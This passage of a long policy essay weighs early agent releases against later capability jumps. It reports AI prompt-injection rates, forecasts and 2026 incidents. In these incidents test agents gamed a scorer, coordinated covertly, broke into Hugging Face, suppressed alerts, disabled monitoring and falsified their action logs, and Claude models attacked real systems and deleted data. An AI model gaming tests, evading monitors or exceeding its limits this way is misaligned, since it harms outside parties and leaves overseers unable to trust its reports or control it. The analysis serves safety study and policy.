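| The same | Opus 5 | 3.8% | 0% (newest safeguards) |

The February figures come from VentureBeat. The tests differ, so the clearest comparison is between the last two rows, which show a large improvement. It came only months after OpenAI said that prompt injection might never be fully solved, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

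The problem is not fully solved, however. In the harder test, 0.3% of attacks still succeeded against another new model, Fable 5, though only in low-severity cases. If attempts were independent, an attacker making 200 attempts at that rate would succeed about 45% of the time. Real attempts overlap, which lowers the attacker's chance of success. For example, at 17.8% per attempt, 200 independent attempts would almost always succeed, but attacks on Opus 4.6 without safeguards failed in about a fifth of cases.

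The vulnerability carried over from weak agents to strong ones, so early work on it remained useful. The defences, however, became less effective. Against the newer attacks, the best safeguards of November 2025 lowered the success rate on Opus 4.5 by less than one percentage point. Anthropic's method for producing defences lasted better. The company keeps a library of attacks, adds each new one that works, and trains later models and filters on the collection. The attacks come from automated attackers, hired testers and monitoring of real use. Only the monitoring requires a public release, and Anthropic has not published how much monitoring has contributed.

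The knowledge also spreads unevenly between companies. VentureBeat compared developers' safety documents in the spring of 2026 and found that Anthropic had published prompt injection tests for four kinds of agent work, OpenAI for one, and Google for none.

Anthropic used its better defences to give Claude in Chrome more freedom. The agent no longer needs the user's approval for every action, because a separate AI system checks each one against the user's request and blocks any that don't match. Developers therefore offset some of the safety they gain from experience by allowing riskier uses. Zvi had expected something like this in 2023.

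### Zvi's forecasts

*On AutoGPT* ended with a long list of predictions, which Zvi expected to look silly within weeks. The ones about incidents and warnings have been fairly accurate.

| Forecast in April 2023 | Outcome by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Early agents will not cause a string of major incidents | Right |
| Prompt injection will be a major problem for agents that can read email or roam the internet | Right |
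| Agents will waste money in incidents of growing size | Unclear; the best-documented harm is to data and security |
| At least one agent will spread widely when it really shouldn't have | Arguably right, given how many copies of OpenClaw were exposed |
| Economic pressure will take agents "off the leash" | Right, though automatic checks have partly replaced human approval |
| Evaluators will find abilities that should rule out a release, and the company will add safeguards and release anyway | Partly right |
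| By the end of 2023, agents will be loose on the internet with no way for people to shut them down | Wrong about the date |
| People will be in denial about what this implies | Partly right |

Zvi's forecast about releases was partly right, judging by OpenAI's Astra model. OpenAI paused work on Astra after it passed a "critical threshold" in hacking ability, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for 'radical transparency' in wake of OpenAI attack*. Zvi had not predicted a pause. But OpenAI added safeguards, and by November Astra was one of the strongest models available to the public.

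The best evidence for the forecast about denial is *What Makes a Warning Shot?*, an August 2026 essay that lists warnings from the preceding nine months. The first came in November 2025, when Anthropic reported that Chinese state hackers had used Claude Code in a spying campaign. CircleID reports that the campaign targeted 30 organisations and succeeded against a handful, and that 80 to 90% of the work was done without direct human control. Congress held one hearing, which also covered quantum and cloud computing.

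Over the following winter, somebody used Claude and ChatGPT to attack nine Mexican government agencies and stole hundreds of millions of records, including those of domestic violence victims. In April, Anthropic disclosed deep inside a 244-page document that Claude Mythos Preview had broken out of a test environment and posted on public web pages. On 1 July, the security company Sysdig described JadePuffer, a ransomware operation that an AI agent seemed to be running from start to finish. JadePuffer had still not been stopped in August. It is the closest match to Zvi's forecast of agents that nobody can shut down, though people may well control it.

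Politicians did not respond much to any of these events. The essay says this was partly because hardly anyone with authority had said that most of them mattered. Three weeks after JadePuffer, OpenAI did say that an incident of its own mattered.

### Agents under test in real systems

In July 2026, OpenAI tested how well its models could hack by giving tens of thousands of agents separate tasks in isolated environments, without the safeguards it uses in its products. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them discovered a way to leave messages for one another, and that about 700 then joined an attack on Hugging Face. Many had impossible tasks. They had already worked out how to produce the right answers by cheating, but wrongly believed that the automatic scorer would also check their method. They attacked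 Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked.

The harm was limited. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of code. Inside OpenAI, they read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys. OpenAI says its customers' data was unaffected.

OpenAI had missed smaller warnings of its own. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet. In June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and the staff on duty decided the test did not need to stop. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that the company already had good defences but had not switched them on. OpenAI had learned from experience how to protect its products, but it did not apply what it had learned to its own testing.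 With ChatGPT's usual scaffold and instructions, the model could be more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure. OpenAI's current monitoring would have alerted the security team over a day before the break-in.

*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a search of Anthropic's records prompted by OpenAI's disclosure. Anthropic found three similar cases and later a fourth. In each, Anthropic had told a Claude model that it was in a simulation without internet access, but an error by an outside contractor had left the model connected. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 systems installed, and used a password from one of them to enter a security company's database. Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target, copied user data in bulk and deleted records.

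In July, Anthropic attributed the attacks mostly to the faulty connection, since the models had written that everything around them was simulated. By September it had changed its mind. Anthropic reran Mythos 5 from several points in the record with clearer signs that the target was real. The model acknowledged a greater chance of harm but usually attacked anyway, unless the evidence left no doubt. Anthropic now blames recklessness and biased reasoning, meaning that the models interpreted the evidence in whatever way let them continue.

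Anthropic had seen milder forms of both faults in earlier tests. For example, Fable 5 had made excuses for joining a price-fixing scheme, and Mythos Preview had searched for users' passwords. But Anthropic's pre-release tests gave no warning that Mythos 5's faults would be this severe. People could have learned from the earlier models what kind of failure to expect, but not how severe it would be.

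In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 case, Mythos 5 took a seriously harmful action about 80% of the time. The newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time, which is better but still not safe. Anthropic also found that one type of monitor would have missed the original incident, because Mythos 5's written reasoning led it to treat the target as simulated.

### The response

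A week after OpenAI's disclosure, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help build tools to slow AI development if necessary. Fortune (2026) lists Pachocki and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, among the signatories. On 3 August, the leaders of a congressional subcommittee called Altman in for a briefing, and 15 Republican state attorneys general demanded that OpenAI preserve its records.

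California sued OpenAI on 16 November. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, argues that the company misled the public about its safety and that its testing is a public nuisance. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that the state wants a court order, any profits from the alleged misconduct, and a penalty of $2,500 for each violation. Bonta also counts 80 known incidents, which are cases of lost control that OpenAI reported, not confirmed attacks. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem every major AI laboratory has identified, and no court has ruled yet.

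Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research worked inside OpenAI for six days, and Anthropic gave METR at least eight weeks to study Anthropic's incidents. The OpenAI investigation was voluntary, and the company could remove confidential material from METR's report. According to The Decoder, METR has since called for independent investigations into the causes of such incidents, including whether particular training runs encouraged the behaviour.

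The incidents had less visible effect on the law. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* reports that President Trump signed an order for voluntary evaluations of advanced models in June, before the incidents, so the order was not a response to them. California's suit relies on general laws about unfair business practices and public nuisances.

The companies also tightened their procedures. If a severe alert reaches OpenAI's staff, they must now pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. This rule would have changed what happened in June. But early in October OpenAI reported that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and switch off monitoring, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

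### Late warnings from strong agents

OpenAI called the Hugging Face attack a "warning shot", but in Zvi's plan, warnings come from agents too weak to do much harm. By July 2026, less than two years after Claude's browsing of Yellowstone photos, agents were no longer weak. They found and combined previously unknown security flaws, and Anthropic's models worked on their targets for 10 to 34 hours at a time.

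The agents were less advanced in other ways. They interfered with one another, and they attacked a company to defeat a check that OpenAI had never built. METR and Anthropic found no plan that went beyond passing a test. The incidents may therefore have been an early warning about agents with lasting aims of their own, but they were a late warning about agents that can break into companies, since agents could already do it.

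The next warning may be harder to see. METR found that OpenAI's agents had put a lot of work into falsifying the records of their own actions, and had succeeded on a small scale in about 7% of the records it examined. The agents were trying to fool an automatic scorer, but people use the same records to investigate what agents have done.

The last three years therefore support only part of premise 5. Agents improved gradually, and warnings came at nearly every stage, as Zvi had hoped, but most of the official response came only once agents could break into a well-known company. On this evidence, weak agents do little to prepare governments, though they did more to prepare the people who had to deal with strong agents. By July 2026, developers had monitors they could adapt, and outside investigators knew how to read agents' records. If equally strong agents had been released for the first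 time that summer, after a restriction ended, those people would have had much less to start with.

### What a late day is worth

These events also roughly test Christiano's guess (*v* in the break-even formula) that a day with very powerful AI is worth about two earlier days. As he expected, researchers learned more once they could study dangerous behaviour directly. In six days at OpenAI, three investigators saw agents divide up work, take risks for the group and tamper with evidence, which nobody could have seen by watching AutoGPT for a year. Anthropic could change one piece of evidence in Mythos 5's record and see whether the attack continued, an experiment that requires a model that carries out attacks.

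The difference in political response was even larger. The spying campaign of November 2025 led to one hearing. Within four months of OpenAI's disclosure, Congress had demanded a briefing, several states had opened inquiries, and the largest state had sued. Christiano's factor of two looks low for this kind of work.

It may be too high for safety engineering. Anthropic's defences against prompt injection took 22 months of attack and repair, and each round depended on the results of the previous one. There is also more work to fit into the available time later on. METR's investigators had more than a thousand very long records to read, and they left much of the analysis to AI agents that they described as often unreliable. METR expects a full investigation of such an incident to take weeks or months, and agents could become twice as capable, by METR's own measure, before a long investigation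 is finished.

Days late in AI development are also less valuable if nobody can use them to slow down. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that AI leaders increasingly agree a slowdown may be necessary, but that no company thinks it can slow down alone. Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) reports that Altman was in Washington a week after the disclosure, pressing for a quick rollout of OpenAI's latest model.

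### The price of learning from products

Early products attract customers, investors and competitors, all of which speed up the development of stronger agents. Asana, Canva, DoorDash and others were already building on computer use when Anthropic announced it. Even a serious incident can help the developer's business. Lawfare pointed out that OpenAI's apology to Hugging Face also advertised how advanced its models were, and that Hugging Face then joined an OpenAI programme for defensive use of the same models.

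The usual reply is that someone else would have released such agents anyway. In 2025, Anthropic called browser-using agents "inevitable" and noted that others were already appearing. That was a fair description of 2025, but Anthropic had been the first leading developer to offer computer use, in October 2024, and its model scored about twice as high as the nearest rival. Anthropic may have helped start the race that it later gave as a reason to hurry. Christiano's clawback is a better reply, though it recovers only part of the time lost.

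People may also get used to incidents. By the time the staff on duty at OpenAI let the test continue in June, agents there had been getting around their restrictions for weeks. The public response to the Hugging Face incident shows that people can still react to a warning after ignoring several others, but this incident was far more dramatic than the earlier ones. If each warning has to be larger than the last to get attention, a gradual rise in capability loses much of its advantage. Zvi's remedy is to decide in advance what will count as an alarm. OpenAI's pause on Astra is an encouraging example, because the company's safety rules had already defined the critical threshold.

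Strong agents may fail in ways that weak ones never do. A single weak agent could not have revealed that hundreds of agents would form teams across separate tests. OpenAI thinks this behaviour grew out of training models to work together, which was rare in 2023. But the underlying cause of the incident was cheating for a higher score, and OpenAI's own example of that is a game-playing program from a decade ago that circled a boat-racing course collecting points instead of finishing. Researchers had understood the basic fault for years without finding a reliable fix, and more years of products might not have produced one.

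The objection these events support most is that controlled research could teach the same lessons without a wide release. Nearly all the published figures on prompt injection come from tests, and so does what researchers learned from the incidents of 2026. Anthropic argues that testing inside a company cannot reproduce the variety of sites, requests and attacks in real use. Tests may also be a poor guide to how models behave outside them. In Anthropic's simulation of the Mythos 5 case, the newer models did harm only after writing that the situation was simulated, so nobody can be sure how they would act in a real one. A pilot with 1,000 users is a sensible compromise because it provides real conditions at a small scale.

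But controlled research has not always kept agents contained. The OpenAI and Anthropic agents that broke into real systems were all being tested without the safeguards that customers get. A ban on agent products that still let developers test agents privately would not have stopped any of those break-ins.

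## How the form of a restriction changes the outcome

Instead of banning agent products, a rule could stop outsiders from building scaffolds, forbid all research on agents, cap the training of stronger models, or let agents do more as they pass safety tests.

A restriction leads to a later jump only if it ends suddenly or someone evades it, and capabilities then catch up. Stein-Perlman, writing for AI Impacts, thought a sudden end was plausible but far from inevitable. A law might expire, or end when a condition written into it is met. A court might strike it down, or a government might repeal it, alarmed by a rival country's progress.

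| Restriction | What keeps improving | Who can still build agents | Likely end | Jump afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No release of agent products | Models and developers' private agents | Developers; anyone with a downloadable model | Expiry or repeal | Large and immediate for the public, none for developers |
| No outside scaffolds on a developer's models | Models and the developer's own agents | The developer; users of other models | The company changes its terms, or users leave | Small while downloadable models are close behind |
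| No agent research or release | Models for chat and search | People who break the rule | Evasion or repeal | Probably the largest in agents |
| No training of stronger models | Scaffolds, chips and the use of existing models | Everyone | Expiry, repeal or evasion abroad | Small in agents, possibly large in models |
| Permissions that widen with tests | Whatever has passed so far | Developers who pass | In steps | Small at each step if the tests work |

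### A ban on release alone

Stein-Perlman expected that a ban on release would still let developers work out how to build stronger systems, because they learn a great deal from training and testing. In the invented example of the office tasks, a company's private agents could climb from 30 points to about 65 in two years while the public's stayed at 30. Once the ban ended, the company could release its private agents, and the public's agents would improve by about 35 points in a day. This is the most abrupt of the five endings, because nobody has to catch up first. The private agents would probably fall somewhat short of 65, since the company would have lost income from customers and evidence of how agents fail in real use.

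Stein-Perlman also distinguished two benefits of AI progress: it gives safety researchers models to study, and it helps society prepare for stronger systems. Researchers can study an unreleased model if its developer shares it with them. Society's preparation mostly requires wide use, although frightening demonstrations can partly substitute for it. A ban on release therefore prevents most of that preparation, and a company that shares its models with no one prevents much of the safety research.

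It also leaves the strongest agents where outsiders cannot see them. OpenAI used the main model behind the Hugging Face break-in only internally. Legal 500's *Two-Minute Recap IT Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026) reports that in October 2026, three US agencies published ten practices for handling agents that take significant actions without instructions during training or evaluation. The practices address the right problem, but they are voluntary.

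### Closed models and downloadable ones

A company that keeps its model on its own servers can limit what outsiders build with it. Davidson and colleagues suggested that developers analyse the prompts and replies passing through their interfaces and stop risky enhancements by removing features or limiting how often a customer can call the model.

Anthropic imposed a limit of this kind in April 2026, though not for safety reasons. The Next Web (2026) reports that subscribers could no longer use their monthly allowance to run Claude through outside scaffolds such as OpenClaw. Some faced costs up to 50 times higher. OpenClaw's creator, who had joined OpenAI in February, called the decision a betrayal of open-source developers. According to The Decoder, Anthropic did this because it was short of capacity, and people could still run outside agents by paying for the extra use.

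The limit had no visible immediate effect on OpenClaw's development. Monthly code changes fell only in June, and users could switch to other models. The limit applied to outside scaffolds but not to Anthropic's own Claude Code, so it favoured Anthropic's agents over everyone else's. A stricter limit made for safety would also favour the developer's own agents.

Downloadable models limit what any such restriction can achieve. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared two of them, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with older closed models. On 70 short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months before it. On a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a model released just under seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been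 six to ten months.

If the same gap held for agents' work in general and the time horizon kept doubling every 110 days, outsiders with downloadable models would have agents with a quarter to a half of the leaders' time horizon. If the closed companies then reopened their interfaces, the time horizon of outsiders' agents would grow two- to fourfold, which is noticeable but far smaller than the jump Zvi feared. However, AISI warns against applying its result to other abilities. It also found unusually large advances in two closed models in April 2026, and did not know whether downloadable models would match them as quickly.

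Price gives people little reason to stay with closed models. AISI estimated that a long run of the network attack cost $85 with Anthropic's Opus models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though DeepSeek's model did not get as far. Developers can train a downloadable model to refuse harmful requests, but people who have its weights can often undo that training easily. The developer cannot monitor private copies or recall them.

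A rule that covers downloadable models therefore has to work before release, when only a few companies have the weights. China proposed something close to this in October 2026. CNews' *Китай ограничит вывоз технологий* (2026) reports that a draft list of export restrictions includes advanced models and agents that work with little human involvement. Foreign customers could still use Chinese AI through websites and cloud services, but running the models outside China would need official permission. The criteria for restriction include at least 10²⁶ operations of training compute and at least 2 trillion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). However, AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft exempts technology developers have already made public, so it would not take any existing downloadable model away from people who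 build agents.

### A ban that includes research

A ban on research would forbid people from writing scaffolds or training models on long tasks, even in private. The ban would be very hard to enforce against scaffolds, since a working one needs only about 100 lines of code. Training is easier to detect because it needs many chips, but many training runs are small. Stein-Perlman pointed out that monitoring every run above 10²⁶ operations is far easier than monitoring every run above 10²⁰, and that any fixed threshold becomes harder to police as chips spread.

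Davidson and colleagues estimated that GPT-4's training took roughly 2 × 10²⁵ operations, and found that most enhancements needed less than 1% as much extra training. That is below 2 × 10²³ operations, so a rule that applied only above 10²⁶ would have had a threshold at least 500 times too high to cover them. The researchers concluded that rules about large training runs need to extend to later enhancements and to the way people use models. Reinforcement learning for today's best agents takes a much larger share of the training budget, so the same rule might cover a leading company's run but not a small one.

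The ban would therefore restrict large companies far more than individuals. It would also leave more unused ability than the other restrictions, because models would keep improving for other uses. This is the case in the office example where agents go from 30 points to 70 in three months.

A forum post, *An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research*, gives a more formal reason to worry. It adds up progress from spending, chips and software, each on a logarithmic scale, and assumes that very rapid progress begins once the total reaches a fixed level, at which AI can do most research. If people have made little software progress by then, more of the total must have come from spending and chips. That leaves more software improvements to find and more computing power to run AI researchers who can find them.

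On this reasoning, work on scaffolds could make the later acceleration safer. A very elaborate scaffold might give people ten expensive AI researchers in 2029, when they would otherwise get ten thousand cheap ones in 2030. People would encounter the new ability sooner, but at a scale they could handle. The author chose several of the model's numbers arbitrarily, spent 33 hours on the post, and said it could be wrong in important ways. The model also leaves out the value of the year lost by reaching that level sooner, which is why Christiano hesitated to speed agents up.

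### A cap on training while agents continue

Ladish wanted to pause stronger models and restrict agents at the same time. If only training were capped, people could keep building agents from existing models and close the current gap. In the office example, agents' scores would rise from 30 points to about 40 and then improve more slowly. The agent overhang would shrink, but a compute overhang could grow.

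Nora Belrose's *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023) argues against such a cap on three grounds. One is that safety researchers need to try their ideas on capable systems, see what goes wrong and correct it. Before GPT-3 they had no such system. Belrose thinks most of the theory they produced then was useless or misleading, and that a pause would return them to similar conditions.

Her argument about overhang starts from the observation that most proposed pauses would let work on chips continue, because chips have too many other uses for governments to stop it. Between 2006 and 2021, graphics chip performance per dollar doubled about every 2.5 years. At that rate, a dollar would buy 16 times as much performance after a ten-year pause and 256 times as much after twenty years. If the pause ended all at once, developers could use the whole improvement in their next training runs. Cheaper chips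 would also make existing models more capable during the pause, because people could afford to run them many times on a problem and compare the results.

Better chips matter much less over a shorter pause. At Belrose's rate, chips improve by a factor of 2.3 in three years, compared with the factor of 64 that the forum commenter assumed when replying to RobertM. Most of the overhang after a three-year pause would have to come from larger budgets, which depend on whether investors keep paying for data centres during the pause.

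Belrose says that ending a pause gradually would help but could not solve the problem completely, because the legal limit would still rise faster than chips would have improved on their own. If a ten-year pause were phased out over five years, developers would have to absorb the 16-fold improvement that built up during the pause and a further fourfold improvement during the phase-out, for a combined 64-fold improvement. Available performance would double every ten months instead of the usual 30, though people would still have five years to react. Belrose doubts that politicians would keep to such a timetable once lifting the pause had become a partisan fight.

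Her remaining objection is that work would move to places with weaker rules. Reckless researchers would emigrate or work remotely for foreign laboratories, illegal projects would rent chips abroad, and governments outside the pause would try to get ahead. This partly offsets her worry about overhang, because the two dangers cannot both be at their worst in the same pause. If foreign developers keep advancing at nearly the usual pace, the world as a whole has less unused potential, and the countries that paused mostly have to copy what already exists.

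A worldwide agreement that lasted until something better replaced it would avoid both, since there would be nowhere to go and no sudden end. Belrose thinks such an agreement is very unlikely, and she would oppose it even if it were possible, because she fears that a global authority strong enough to enforce it could become a permanent tyranny. Her objection would apply even if there were no overhang.

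Belrose also thought GPT-4 was about as well aligned with its users' wishes as a model could be, and that later systems would be relatively easy to align. The agents that broke into real companies in 2026 make this look too optimistic, but what investigators learned from them supports her point about feedback.

### Pauses that depend on tests

A conditional pause begins when a model crosses a threshold set in advance, and ends when its developer can show that the safeguards are good enough. It comes later than a blanket pause, so researchers have stronger models to study while it lasts, which answers much of Belrose's first objection. It may also be easier to agree on, because companies do not have to give up anything they already sell, and few people would defend releasing a system that had failed a reasonable test. Support for a long pause is likely to be greater once there is clear evidence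 of danger.

This approach depends entirely on the tests, and a company can train its model to pass a particular test, or a model can detect that it is being tested. The approach is also harder to explain than a blanket ban and leaves more room to argue over definitions. Less careful developers can catch up while a careful one waits. An overhang still builds up during each pause, but it stays small if the pauses are short and permissions return one at a time. Stein-Perlman likewise advised governments to plan what comes after a ceiling, and preferred safety audits or a gradually rising limit over a ceiling that simply ends.

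OpenAI's pause in August 2026 worked partly in this way, because its safety rules had already set the threshold that Astra appeared to reach. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the pause was the first time OpenAI had stopped any development over safety, and that work on customer products continued.

Research resumed in stages. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the company first stopped research runs in which models could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then checked each kind of work separately before allowing that work to restart, and prioritized safety research. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) adds that the largest training run restarted on 28 August under stricter rules, while some smaller experiments remained on hold. Access to Astra's most advanced hacking abilities would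 also widen in stages, from a small group of testers to more people who defend computer systems.

Before release, OpenAI gave its models extremely hard hacking tasks and a chance to attack the surrounding infrastructure instead. An older model without its usual safeguards tried to attack it in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. A result like this should lead to wider permissions, but OpenAI had based the test on an incident it already understood, and the second pause, in September, followed a different failure. OpenAI also set the threshold, ran the test and judged the outcome itself.

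Companies can also drop their promises. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that Anthropic had committed to pausing if its models outgrew its ability to control them, and withdrew the commitment in February 2026. Anthropic still paused some of its training that summer, according to Kahn's *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face* (2026). Without a law or an agreement between companies, a conditional pause depends on whether each company thinks at the time that it can accept the consequences of pausing.

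### Safety margins

A test measures what a model can do with today's scaffolds, but the same model may do more with next year's. Davidson and colleagues therefore recommend testing with the best enhancements available and treating the result as a lower bound. They also suggest a safety buffer, with protective measures beginning at a level of ability below the one people consider dangerous.

The time horizon can show how this would work, although the formula is not theirs. Suppose a developer considers an agent dangerous once its horizon reaches *H*. It also expects better scaffolds and cheap extra training to multiply a model's horizon by *m* before the next test. It should then act when a test gives a horizon of

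*H*/*m*

If the horizon of new models doubles every *d* days, a margin of *m* makes the safeguards start *d* log₂ *m* days earlier. With a doubling time of 110 days, they start 110 days earlier for a margin of 2 and about 255 days earlier for a margin of 5.

The right margin depends on how much tests usually underestimate a model's ability. METR found little difference between its own simple scaffolds and the best commercial ones, so a factor of 2 might be generous for a single agent in a decent scaffold. Teams of hundreds of agents probably need a much larger margin, but there is little evidence on how large. The margin also has to last longer for a downloadable model, because it must cover every improvement anyone may make later. The developer of a closed model can retest it every few months and tighten the rules. Davidson and colleagues similarly argue that a developer who monitors how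 people use a model can manage with a smaller margin.

Anthropic's 2023 policy built its margin into the scoring. It counted a task as passed if the model succeeded only 10% of the time, and the model met the threshold if it passed half of the tasks. This margin is large because on METR's curve, with the same steepness as in the earlier example (*k* = 0.6), an agent succeeds 10% of the time on tasks about 39 times as long as those it completes half the time. Counting rare successes is also a sensible way to anticipate better scaffolds, because in the experiments by Kim and colleagues, tuning a scaffold mostly made a model reliable at tasks it could already do occasionally.

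This answers part of Alfour's complaint that evaluators would have to be better at elicitation than everyone who later works on a model. With a margin, they only have to estimate how much the best future scaffold could add, rather than find it. They may still guess wrong, as they probably would have about reasoning models in 2023. Too wide a margin puts expensive safeguards on harmless agents and gives companies a reason to ignore the rule.

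A safety margin addresses agent overhang directly, without banning agents or speeding up their development. People can keep building scaffolds and learning from them, so less unused capability builds up, and safeguards are in place before someone finds a scaffold that makes a model dangerous.

### Limits on agents in 2026

The clearest official limits on agents so far come from China. Bloomberg Law's *China Moves to Curb OpenClaw AI Use at Banks, State Agencies* (2026) reports that in March 2026, government agencies and state-owned companies, including the largest banks, received notices warning them not to install OpenClaw on office computers. Some staff who already had it were told to report it for a security check. The Star's *China moves to curb use of OpenClaw AI at banks, state agencies* (2026) adds that some employees also could not install it on their own phones if they used the company's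 network.

The notices, or at least the worry behind them, had some effect. The Online Citizen's *China restricts OpenClaw AI on government devices amid security concerns* (2026) reports that people were paying to have OpenClaw removed a few weeks after others had paid strangers to install it. But while the state was limiting agents in its own offices, city governments from Shenzhen to Wuxi were offering subsidies worth millions of yuan to startups that built on OpenClaw, according to a Bloomberg report quoted in Slashdot's *China Moves To Curb OpenClaw AI Use At Banks, State Agencies*. The Chinese AI company MiniMax had launched its own version in late February.

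National guidelines followed in May. City News Service's *China Unveils First Comprehensive AI Agent Regulations* describes mandatory standards, registration and product recalls for agents in high-risk fields such as healthcare, and self-regulation in low-risk ones. Users keep the final decision, and a national platform is to give agents digital identities so officials can trace them. The guidelines also aim for 70% adoption of agents and similar systems across major industries by 2027. Buza and Giardini (2026), in *Global Digital Policy Roundup*, call the guidelines "implementation opinions", which suggests guidance more than binding law. They are closer to risk-based permissions than to a ban, and should leave little unused ability in the low-risk fields.

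Elsewhere, officials have mostly relied on laws they already had. In November, four leading regulators said that organisations using agents remain responsible for following existing rules (Poultney, 2026, *Agentic AI Is Not Outside Existing Rules, Regulators Say*). This approach slows the use of agents only where a company fears liability for their mistakes.

An employer's ban can still produce a small jump. A state bank that forbids agents for two years doesn't affect how fast they improve elsewhere. When it lifts the ban, it can install an agent two years more advanced than those it first banned on the same day, and its staff will have had no practice with the weaker ones. Letting a few employees test agents during those two years, without access to customers' accounts, would avoid most of this jump at little risk to the bank.
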